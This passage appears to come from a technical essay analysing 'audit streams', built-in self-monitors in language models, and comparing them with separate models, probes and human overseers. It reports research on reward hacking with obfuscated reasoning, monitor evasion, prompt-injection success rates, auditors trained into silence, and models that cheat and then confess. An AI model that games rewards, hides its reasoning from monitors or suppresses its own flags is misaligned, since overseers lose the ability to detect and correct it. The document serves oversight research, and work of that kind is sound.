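The gaps in different models' knowledge overlap more than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

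These figures say something about m if the auditor checks by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. It then misses an error only when it makes the same one:

m = P(auditor wrong | task stream wrong) × P(same wrong answer | both wrong)

The 60% from Kim and colleagues is the second factor. If a different model gets half of the task stream's failed questions wrong, then m = 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. The 79.0% from Jin and colleagues corresponds roughly to the whole product for a model checking itself. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that a different model would be a better checker than the model itself and would still miss many errors.

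*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that combines both factors. Among pairings in which at least one model is wrong, it is the share in which both give the same wrong answer. This share can't be higher than m, because the pairings also include cases where the task stream is right and only the other model is wrong. An overseer who used it as a miss rate might therefore underestimate how often the auditor misses errors.

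Using many models doesn't necessarily solve the problem of shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but nobody could have known which without an answer key. An overseer could instead review every answer on which the models disagree, which would catch more errors than a majority vote but also flag many correct answers.

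When two models agree, their confidence is not a safe guide to whether they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Claude models on 46 hard science questions and found that they shared some wrong answers that each gave consistently when asked repeatedly. This evidence is weak, because the sample was tiny and the overlap wasn't statistically significant.

The problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models make fewer surface-level errors, such as contradicting themselves, so their remaining mistakes are harder for a checker to notice. If a new model halves the error rate from 10% to 5%, but the auditor's miss rate doubles from 20% to 40%, the share of tasks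 with an undetected error stays at 2%.

### The same context

Two copies of a model can judge the same action differently because of the surrounding text. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of code and other actions. Sometimes the model rated an action presented in the user's message in a new conversation. Other times it rated the action in the conversation where it had produced it, either in the same response or in a follow-up turn.

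The coding test measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones, using AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a better rating than a randomly chosen broken one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated its own patches in a new conversation, 0.92 in a follow-up, and 0.89 in the same response as the patch. Most of the decline came from higher ratings for broken patches. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches in both formats where GPT-5 did worse, so the format alone doesn't explain the decline.

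Telling a model that it had written the patch hardly changed its rating of the patch. The bias appeared when the conversation showed the patch as the model's earlier output. Letting the model reason more didn't consistently reduce the bias. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction.

GPT-5 had the same weights in all three formats and gave nearly perfect ratings in a new conversation, so the shared context caused the trouble here. In the study by Jin and colleagues, a strong bias remained even in a new conversation. One plausible explanation is that GPT-5 could recognise a broken patch when it considered the code afresh, whereas the medical models couldn't identify the relevant detail in the image under any conditions.

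An audit stream resembles the same-response format because the model writes the work and the judgement together, with access to all the earlier text. But Su and colleagues train the model to examine the task stream, while a chat model has no such training for its own earlier replies, so the auditor may avoid some of the bias. An experimenter could test this by copying a finished solution into the user's input stream and comparing the auditor's remarks with those it writes when the same solution is in the task stream. More objections to the copy would suggest the bias that Khullar and colleagues found.

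A fresh context doesn't always help as much as it did for GPT-5. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) inserted 150 errors into 30 programs, documents and scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Reviews in a fresh session reached an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the same session and 21.7% for a second review in the same session. The advantage over the second review persisted across repeated runs, but the small advantage over the single review could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper claimed a clear advantage over both, but that claim no longer held after Song excluded one run whose records he could not verify.

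These results fit the findings of Khullar and colleagues reasonably well, because Song inserted the errors and self-leniency tends to be weakest when a model reviews errors it didn't make. The low scores are also a warning, since even the fresh reviews found only about 27% of the errors.

### Instructions hidden in the input

The streams can also fail together because they read the same malicious text. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a message or document, hoping the model will follow them. If the task stream obeys an injected instruction, the auditor might obey it too, or accept it as part of the task.

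Su and colleagues tested whether separate streams make a model harder to mislead. They put the developer's instructions, the user's text and the model's answer in separate streams. For comparison, they trained an ordinary model on the same examples merged into one stream. The models had 7 billion and 4 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded in three of the tests.

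| Test | 7B, one stream | 7B, separate streams | 4B, one stream | 4B, separate streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ-ID | 76.00 | 42.23 | 80.69 | 41.91 |
| TensorTrust | 75.56 | 54.75 | 74.55 | 47.07 |
| Gandalf | 97.57 | 96.19 | 98.81 | 95.71 |

StruQ-ID hides an instruction in the material the model is given to work on. In TensorTrust, an attacker tries to make the model grant access without the right code, and in Gandalf, an attacker tries to obtain a secret password. Separate streams help considerably in StruQ-ID and TensorTrust, but barely in Gandalf. The merged control is fairly convincing evidence that the format caused the improvement. The attacks' success rates are high partly because Su and colleagues deliberately used models without safety training and did not train them to resist attacks.

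None of this shows whether an injected instruction can sway an auditor. The models in this experiment had no audit stream, and the scoring covered only the answer, for example by checking it for the password. Su and colleagues also illustrate their idea with a document that has its own stream and a thinking stream that identifies the malicious text, but in the experiment the malicious text arrived in the user's stream.

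An overseer needs to know how often the auditor fails when an attack on the task stream succeeds, and that figure is missing. Out of 100 attacks on the 7-billion-weight model, about 42 would succeed. If an auditor also failed 42% of the time, but independently, about 18 attacks would succeed without a warning. If the same texts always misled both streams, all 42 would succeed without a warning. The auditor might miss fewer attacks than in either case, because its job is to comment on text rather than carry out instructions. But an attacker who knew about the auditor could write instructions aimed at it as well.

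### When each stream can read the other

The task stream can also read the auditor's remarks, which creates two further ways for the streams to fail together.

If the auditor approves a false step, that approval becomes part of what the task stream reads next and may make it more likely to build on the step. The auditor then reads further work that assumes the step is correct. Jin and colleagues observed a similar effect when they fed a model's verdicts back to it over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the answers that were wrong at the start were still wrong at the end, with the model's approval. The model corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them. An audit stream exchanges information with the task stream at every step, so an early false approval could affect many later steps. However, the smaller model that Su and colleagues tested did get better at logic puzzles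 with an auditor, so feedback within one model can be useful.

The task stream could also learn which actions draw objections and present them differently. Blocking its access to the audit stream with one-way attention might not prevent this, because the same network writes both streams and may be able to predict the auditor's objections without seeing them. A separate model with different weights is harder to predict, at least until the task model has had many chances to learn how it responds.

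Nobody has yet reported a task stream that works around its auditor, and the small models that Su and colleagues trained had no obvious reason to do so. But Khullar and colleagues argue that monitors in general can judge their own model's work leniently, much as a colluding monitor would, without intending to collude. The auditor could therefore still fail along with the model even if an overseer has ruled out bad intentions.

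### Four observers

An overseer who doesn't want to rely only on an audit stream could use the same model in a separate context, a different model, or a probe. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes each token. Developers train it on examples with labels such as "harmful" and "harmless". In the simplest kind, which is called a linear probe, the score for a text of n tokens is

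score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ + b

Here xⱼ is the activation vector for token j at one chosen layer, w is a list of weights the probe learned, and b is a constant. If the score passes a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds only a few simple calculations.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as a language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide.

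| Observer | What it reads | What it shares with the model | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit stream | All streams, up to the previous step | Weights, context and stored calculations | Special training, and some delay |
| Same model, separate context | Whatever the developer passes to it | Weights | A second run over the record |
| Different model | Whatever the developer passes to it | Possibly training data and common misconceptions | Up to about double, if the monitor is equally capable |
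| Probe | The model's activations | The model's internal representation of the text | Very small, after training |

The audit stream has the fullest view of the four because attention gives it access to every earlier token and the stored calculations for those tokens. Nobody has to decide which parts of a long record to send to a monitor. The audit stream is also as capable as the model it audits, which could matter a great deal for a frontier model. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring everything with a comparably capable model could double the cost, so a developer may settle for a weaker monitor. That monitor might not understand advanced code that the audit stream could follow easily.

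The audit stream also has more in common with the model than any other observer does, so it has the most ways to fail when the model fails. Using the same model in a separate context as the auditor takes more compute, but it can avoid the self-leniency that Khullar and colleagues found, and the developer can withhold the task stream's explanations or an untrusted document from it. A different model also avoids some of the model's knowledge gaps, especially if it comes from another company.

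A probe doesn't depend on the model writing anything, so it might detect a danger that the network represents internally but the audit stream never mentions. But if the network represents a dangerous dose as safe, the activations may contain nothing for the probe to find. A probe also gives only a score, and it can fail on text unlike its training examples. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. Averaging over thousands of tokens can hide a short harmful passage, so they designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead. These did better on long texts, but attackers who adapted to the probes could still often evade them.

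The tests by Kramár and colleagues also covered only what users typed, not what the model wrote or did. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports preliminary experiments in which probes recognised harmful prompts better than much larger language models did, so using less compute doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy on a well-defined task. But *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that even an AUROC of 0.998 doesn't prove a probe has identified malicious content. The probe might have learned some other difference between the two sets of examples, and that difference might not exist in an agent's real work.

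A developer can combine an audit stream with one of the other observers. The share of tasks with an undetected error is then

P(error) × P(audit stream misses | error) × P(second observer misses | error that the audit stream missed)

If a model has an error rate of 10% and the audit stream misses 70% of those errors, a second observer that misses 40% of what remains would reduce undetected errors from 7% to 2.8%. When choosing the second observer, the developer should therefore measure its miss rate on the errors that the audit stream misses. A separate model that catches 50% of all errors by itself may catch only a third of those that get past the audit stream, which would leave 4.7% undetected. A probe that catches only 40% of all errors, but half of the audit stream's misses, would leave 3.5% and use much less compute. The developer would also have to compare the two candidates' false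 alarms, because either one would add its own to the audit stream's.

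## What training may do to an audit stream

A miss rate describes a model at the time it was measured. If the developer keeps training the model, the auditor may get worse at detecting faults, or it may still detect them but stop recording them. The second problem is hard to notice because the audit stream looks the same as one for a model that has stopped making mistakes.

### "Alongside rather than against"

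In their appendix, Su and colleagues describe audit streams as "trained alongside rather than against the solution stream", and they expect this to avoid the pressure towards obfuscation that earlier researchers found. Their argument seems to be that models learn to hide misbehaviour when training penalises the text that reveals it. Nothing penalises the auditor's remarks, so training should not teach it to leave them out.

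Su and colleagues are right about their own training, which gives the auditor credit only for imitating the remarks in its examples. But companies also use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Su and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning on their stream models, so they haven't tested their claim under the kind of training where the pressure would arise.

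The argument also assumes that a model learns to hide things only if training penalises text that reveals them. Two 2025 studies cited in the appendix bear on this. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues trained a model against a monitor that read its chain of thought. According to Su and colleagues' summary, the model obfuscated its reasoning and continued to misbehave undetected. That result fits the assumption, but in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori and colleagues found that supervising only the output can have the same effect. So an auditor might become less candid even if the developer never penalises its remarks.

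### How a reward reaches the auditor

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a common form of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. This includes the tokens in the chain of thought, even when the reward is based only on the answer.

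Nobody has settled how to apply this to an audit stream, but the natural extension would be

update = A_task · Σₜ ∇ log p(task token t) + A_audit · Σₜ ∇ log p(audit token t)

where ∇ log p is the direction in which to change the weights to make a token more likely, and A_task and A_audit are the advantages that the developer applies to the two streams. The simplest choice is to use the same advantage for both.

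With that choice, the auditor gets credit or blame for whatever happens in the task stream. Its remarks can also change what happens, because the task stream reads them. Training then favours remarks that lead to higher reward. The developer can prevent this by setting A_audit to zero. One-way attention alone would stop the remarks from changing the work, but the auditor would still get credit or blame for it.

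The shared weights are harder to deal with. An update that makes certain task tokens more likely also changes the network that writes the audit. Yan and Hewitt, citing Drori and colleagues, say that one reason monitorability may be lost is that the same model writes both the graded output and the reasoning. A model that learns to write confident, tidy solutions may start to write its audits the same way. The stream embedding gives the network a way to keep the two styles separate, but whether it would do so under heavy training is unknown. A developer could give the auditor some weights of its own, but this would make the model more complicated.

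### Rewarding only the answer

Developers often can't write a reward that captures exactly what they want. Yan and Hewitt studied what happens to a model's reasoning when the reward is wrong, using three tasks where they could measure the misbehaviour precisely. In the first, the prompt set a word limit and the model was rewarded for exceeding it. In the second, the model compared two responses that people had liked equally, one from a Gemini model and one from a Claude model, and got a higher reward for favouring the Gemini response. In the third, the model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing some but not all of the tests.

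They trained three openly available models on these rewards, and trained control models from the same starting points on the correct rewards. No reward depended on the chain of thought. By the end of training, the models trained on the wrong rewards exploited them in at least 93% of attempts on the first two tasks and at least 59% on the programming task. A separate monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged only 18% of these attempts on average.

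On the word-limit task, a model could write three times as much as the prompt allowed while reasoning in its chain of thought about staying within the limit. On the programming task, the reasoning in some training runs shrank to phrases like "Output code". Replacing the monitor with a stronger one helped only a little, because much of the reasoning contained nothing for it to detect. Yan and Hewitt also removed the word limit from the prompt, so the reward no longer contradicted the instructions, but the monitor still did badly with two of the three models.

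The results mostly show monitorability staying low while the exploitation increases, rather than degrading as the paper's title describes. The models learned a new kind of misbehaviour without learning to write about it. This is still a problem for an overseer, and it arose from an ordinary training method with no penalty on the reasoning.

An audit stream has one advantage here. The chain of thought in these experiments came before the answer, while an auditor can read the answer as it grows and notice that it has passed the limit. The trouble is what training does next. Suppose an overlong answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. When the auditor stays silent, the answer is always overlong. When it objects, the task stream shortens the answer half the time. If the auditor objects in half of the attempts, the average rewards are

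with an objection: 0.5
without one: 1.0
overall: 0.75

Attempts with an objection have an average advantage of −0.25, and those without one average +0.25. If training applies the same advantage to both streams, objections become rarer, even though the grader's input never included them. The task stream also learns to ignore the objections that remain.

With a correct reward, the same process would help. If the auditor's objections lead the task stream to fix its sums, attempts with objections receive more reward and the auditor learns to object more often. Rewarding only the answer would therefore tend to make the auditor better at reporting faults that the grader can recognise, and train it not to report faults that the grader rewards. An overseer most needs to hear about the second kind, because nobody has noticed them yet.

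Yan and Hewitt also propose a partial remedy. They gave a language model a selection of attempts with their rewards and had it work out what the reward actually favoured. On the programming task, one description it produced was that the reward favours solutions that fail at least one valid test. They then trained a new copy of the original model, adding the description to the prompt in half of the attempts but updating the model as if the prompt had not contained it. This taught the model to write the description into its own reasoning.

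The monitor caught 85% of exploiting attempts on average, up from 18%. The models still exploited the rewards in 79% of attempts, compared with 87% before, so the method mostly makes the misbehaviour easier to detect. It also needs a second round of training and caused false alarms, most of all on the comparison task, where the monitor often flagged models trained on the correct reward. A developer could try the method on an audit stream by adding the description only to what the auditor reads.

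### Penalising the model when the auditor objects

Lowering the reward whenever the auditor raises a flag may teach the model to cheat without flagging it, because the same network does the work and decides whether to write the flag. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, cheating earns 1, and a flag subtracts 0.5. Cheating then earns 0.5 if it is flagged, which is less than honest work, but still earns 1 if it is not.

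This is worse than the situation in the experiment by Baker and colleagues, where the model had to write thoughts that a monitor would not recognise as misbehaviour. A model with a built-in auditor can avoid the penalty just by leaving some slots in the audit stream empty.

Setting A_audit to zero would stop training from rewarding the auditor directly for silence. The penalty would then fall only on the task stream, which would learn to produce work that draws fewer objections, in some cases because the work is better and in others because it only looks better to this auditor. Each update would still affect the audit stream, because the streams share weights.

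A developer could create this penalty by accident. An earlier proposal was to have software hold each command until the auditor clears it. If that software also runs during reinforcement learning, an objection stops the command, the task fails and the reward falls. The auditor would learn to clear commands because that gets the work done. To avoid this, the developer could train the model in a sealed test environment where commands run whatever the auditor writes, and hold commands only in deployment. The model would then face an unfamiliar situation once deployed, because objections would start to block its commands.

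### Rewarding correct flags

Another option is to pay the auditor for being right. A close relative of this is *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), a method for training models to disclose what influenced them. Each prompt contains a planted influence that favours a particular outcome. A language model checks whether the answer matches that outcome, without seeing the reasoning. In a separate call, it checks whether the reasoning cites the influence and commits to the outcome, without seeing the answer. The reward depends on both checks:

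| | Reasoning discloses the influence | Reasoning doesn't disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the outcome | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't match | −2 | 0 |

Suppose a developer used the same numbers for an auditor, with a fault in place of the influence. If the auditor's estimated probability of a fault is p, flagging it earns 4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2 on average, and staying silent earns −2p. Flagging is better whenever p is above 25%. The numbers in the table therefore also set the auditor's threshold for flagging, and a developer who wanted fewer false alarms could raise the penalty for them.

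If both streams shared this reward, the model would do best to make mistakes and report them, because a flagged fault earns 4 and sound work without a flag earns 0. The developer should therefore base A_task on the quality of the work and A_audit on the accuracy of the flags. Even then, an auditor whose remarks can influence the task stream could earn more by leading it into mistakes and flagging them. The auditor wouldn't have to plan this, because training would reinforce any remarks that happened to have that effect. One-way attention would prevent this by keeping the auditor's remarks from reaching the task stream.

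Training an auditor also requires knowing which flags are correct. Planted errors provide these labels, but an auditor trained only on them may miss the errors its own model tends to make. Labels are often missing for real work, and where a developer can reliably identify a fault, penalising it is usually simpler than training the auditor to flag it.

### Confessions

OpenAI has tested a method that separates the two rewards. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that, after finishing an answer, can be prompted to write a second output called a confession. In it the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. The answer's reward doesn't depend on the confession or its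 score.

Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where people can report their own crimes and keep the proceeds. The model can collect one reward for cheating and another for admitting it, so it never has to give up task reward to be honest.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence to suggest that it had complied, but the first sentence, marked 12, has 11 words. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement.

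Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports a false negative rate of 4.4%. It defines this as the probability that the model breaks an instruction and then fails to confess, so the share of violations that go unconfessed depends on how often the model breaks instructions. If it broke them in half of the cases, 8.8% of violations would go unconfessed, and if it broke them in a fifth, 22% would. OpenAI attributes nearly all of the missed violations to confusion, such as the model not realising it had made a mistake, and honesty training can't do much about those.

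In the most encouraging experiment, OpenAI rewarded both the answers and the confessions using a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, which got worse according to a stronger evaluator. But its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI argues that a true account with evidence is usually easier to write than a false one that holds together. The result suggests that a self-report can stay honest while training makes the rest of the model's behaviour worse, even though both come from the same weights. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data, so it is unclear whether the result would hold in a full-sized training run.

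A confession comes after the answer, which makes honesty easier. The model can assess the whole answer instead of guessing how an unfinished one will turn out, and nothing in the confession can change the answer or its reward. An audit stream comes close to this only if the developer scores the two streams separately and stops the task stream from reading the audit. The model could then no longer use the audit's remarks to correct itself. A developer who cares more about oversight than about this self-correction should probably accept that loss, at least during reinforcement learning.

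The confession also comes too late to prevent anything the answer has already done. For an agent, a developer could have software hold each command that is hard to undo while the model writes a short confession. That would combine the separate reward with a chance to step in, but it would bring back some of the waiting that parallel streams are meant to remove. Confessing would also now have a downside, because an admission could block the task, and the developer would need to keep that consequence out of the training reward.

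Another approach is to train for a closer connection between the reasoning and the result. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage of training that maximises the mutual information between the chain of thought and the output:

I(C; O) = H(O) − H(O | C)

Here H(O) is the uncertainty about the output, and H(O | C) is the uncertainty that remains once a reader knows the chain of thought. In tests on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, the objective restored most or all of the lost monitorability. It needs no labels, which is a big practical advantage. But it would need some changes for an audit stream, because an auditor that copied out every line of the task stream would score very well without warning anyone of problems. An auditor needs to add a judgement, so a developer might measure how much information its remarks give about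 whether the work is sound, though that would require labels.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it has accidentally broken it. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, an OpenAI post from May 2026, reports that a new automated system found that graders had seen the reasoning during some of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, though the company could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

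In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agreed but described a kind of damage that the analyses could have missed. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of those attempts, and the grader marked it down each time, the penalty would fall on only 0.0015% of all attempts. Frontier training runs may be so large that even this could teach a model to stop mentioning such goals, while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood Research thought it unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the accident had suppressed such concerning remarks.

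The same thing could happen to an audit stream, because the remarks that matter most to an overseer are also rare. An auditor could keep correcting arithmetic as well as ever but stop mentioning the one deleted backup in ten thousand runs. A developer who tracks only its average performance would see no change. The developer would do better to keep a separate set of tests for rare, serious faults and repeat them throughout training.

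Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research thinks that someone who inspected 100 random inputs to the graders would probably have found it. At a rate of 8%, the chance that none of the 100 would contain the error is about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same inspection would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding it.

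For large-scale checks, Redwood Research suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample of attempts and seeing whether the score changes. A developer could do the same with an audit stream by blanking it in finished records and grading them again. If the score changes, the audit is affecting the grade. This wouldn't reveal the indirect pressure from objections that alter the work, because the work in a finished record is already fixed. To detect that pressure, the developer would have to blank the stream while the model is still working and compare the rewards at the end.

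Hiding the audit from graders is probably necessary, but it doesn't remove the effects of rewarding the output. In its review of the OpenAI incident, Redwood Research considers it very plausible that those effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. It also warns that a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. This could affect even a stream model trained only by imitation. Su and colleagues used Claude Opus models from generations 4.5 to 4.7 to write training conversations, a range that includes the affected Opus 4.6. The accident may have had no effect on these conversations, because they were ordinary outputs, not Opus's chain of thought. But a developer who wants a candid auditor still has to check how candid the model that wrote its examples was.

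## What a person can follow and act on

Even an accurate and candid audit stream may prevent nothing, because a person has to understand its remarks and act on them in time. People read slowly, get used to an agent that is usually right, and may trust the audit more than it deserves.

### Reading speed and writing speed

If the ten-stream model that Su and colleagues trained ran at 30 steps a second, its streams could fill with up to 300 tokens a second, 30 of them from the user. At three-quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English, that is up to 13,500 words a minute. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. To follow every stream at the maximum rate, an overseer would have to read about 57 times as fast.

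Even a single full audit stream would produce 1,350 words a minute. According to Education Progress, an education website, the fastest readers in laboratory tests reach no more than about 800. An overseer could keep up only if more than four-fifths of the stream's slots were empty, and even then would have no time to read the model's work.

The auditors that Su and colleagues tested wrote far more than this. On the logic puzzles, the larger model's audit averaged about 2,455 tokens, which would take nearly eight minutes to read. The model finished the puzzle and the audit in about 79 seconds, if the paper's delay figures are in seconds.

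Slowing the model down would help a person keep up. Su and colleagues suggest that a model coordinating live systems could run at a fixed rate, such as one row per second. All ten streams together would still reach 450 words a minute, but the audit stream alone could not exceed 45, which is easy to follow. However, a 900-token script would take 15 minutes to write.

A short remark also takes time to act on. "Line 40 deletes the only backup" takes a second and a half to read, but the overseer then has to find line 40, decide whether the remark is right and press a button. If this takes ten seconds, the model has taken another 300 steps. A person can therefore read occasional remarks, examine a command that software is holding, or go through a record afterwards, but nobody can read all the streams live. A person who sees a warning about a fast command will usually be too late to stop the command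 unless something else has already done so.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

The overseer can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the work with the power to interrupt, or review alerts as they arrive. An audit stream would give the overseer different information in each case.

An approver needs to know what a command will do and whether anyone could undo it. The audit stream could summarise this in one line beside each request. The agent waits for each decision, so the number of requests matters more than the approver's reading speed. At ten seconds per request, the agent would wait about 83 minutes for 500 commands.

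Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of its requests and that many stop paying close attention over time, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. The 93% figure alone doesn't prove inattention, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. But experienced users also skip manual approval more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let Claude Code run without it in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

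Someone watching a model work needs to know where to look. An audit stream could supply a short running account that notes when the plan changes or something seems wrong. Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users do watch to some extent, because they interrupt more often than new users, as well as approving less. New users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops.

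These figures don't measure how many faults the users caught. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Claude classified the interruptions by reason. Nobody counted the turns that a user should have interrupted but didn't.

Most turns are also too short to show how well people can keep watch for long periods. The median was about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long. An auditor could spare them this by pausing the work when it needs a human judgement. Claude Code already does something similar when it stops to ask for clarification. On complex tasks, it does this more often than users interrupt it.

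A reviewer does other work until software forwards an alert. The audit stream could supply a sentence naming the fault and its location, which is more useful than a risk score alone. This arrangement best suits long runs and large numbers of agents, but it works only if the auditor raises the alert and the reviewer still takes alerts seriously when a real one comes.

Developers combine these jobs and add others. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use coding agents, describes oversight that begins while developers configure the agent and plan the task. An audit stream can't help much at that stage because the model hasn't started the work.

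### How people miss an agent's mistakes

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people supervise a coding agent. Each participant completed six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In another two it contained a fault that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent fault that passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

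Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had results. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. An overseer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the oversight worked. Time spent was a better guide, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

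In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed the fault, they did something beyond running the required checks, but often it could not have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's total charges but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

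A good audit remark, such as "refunds never subtracted", could direct someone straight to that test, but this might not be enough. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal the fault. In 5 of these they didn't recognise what the evidence meant, and in another 4 they recognised the fault but failed to fix it. People might do better with a remark than with a wrong number in their own test output, because the remark describes the problem in words.

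Participants who were more skilled in Python also fixed more silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. People with little skill in a task, who most need an audit stream's help, may therefore be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

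The study also provides weak evidence that attention fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

It would fit the older automation research they cite, in which people monitor a reliable system less closely and become less able to step in when it fails. Someone overseeing a good agent would face a much harder version of this problem than anyone in this study, because weeks of sound work might pass between serious faults. Six short tasks can't show how many faults a person would notice under those conditions.

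People can also believe an agent's account when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser while the user follows a written record and screenshots. One participant asked for a pizza with two side dishes. According to the record, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two.

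On a harder task, working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. Participants found the written record long, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. An audit stream that commented on every step could easily have the same problems.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a good auditor will produce mostly false alerts if serious faults are rare. Let p be the share of actions that are dangerous, d the auditor's detection rate and a its false alarm rate. The share of alerts that are genuine is then

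p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·a)

Anthropic's figures for the classifier that can replace manual approval in Claude Code give realistic values for d and a. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons more carefully about any action it flagged. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The full classifier flagged 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the 52 cases. The quick decision alone flagged 8.5% and missed 6.6%.

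Now suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and 10 are dangerous. That rate is invented, but the rest follows from Anthropic's measurements.

| | Quick decision only | Full classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged, out of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Safe actions flagged | 8,499 | 400 |
| Share of alerts that are genuine | 0.1% | 2% |

With the full classifier, a reviewer would see about 49 alerts for every genuine one. Reviewing all the alerts at two minutes each would take nearly 14 hours. With the quick decision alone, reviewing them would take more than 280 hours and would find one more dangerous action. If dangerous actions were ten times as common, about 17% of the full classifier's alerts would be genuine.

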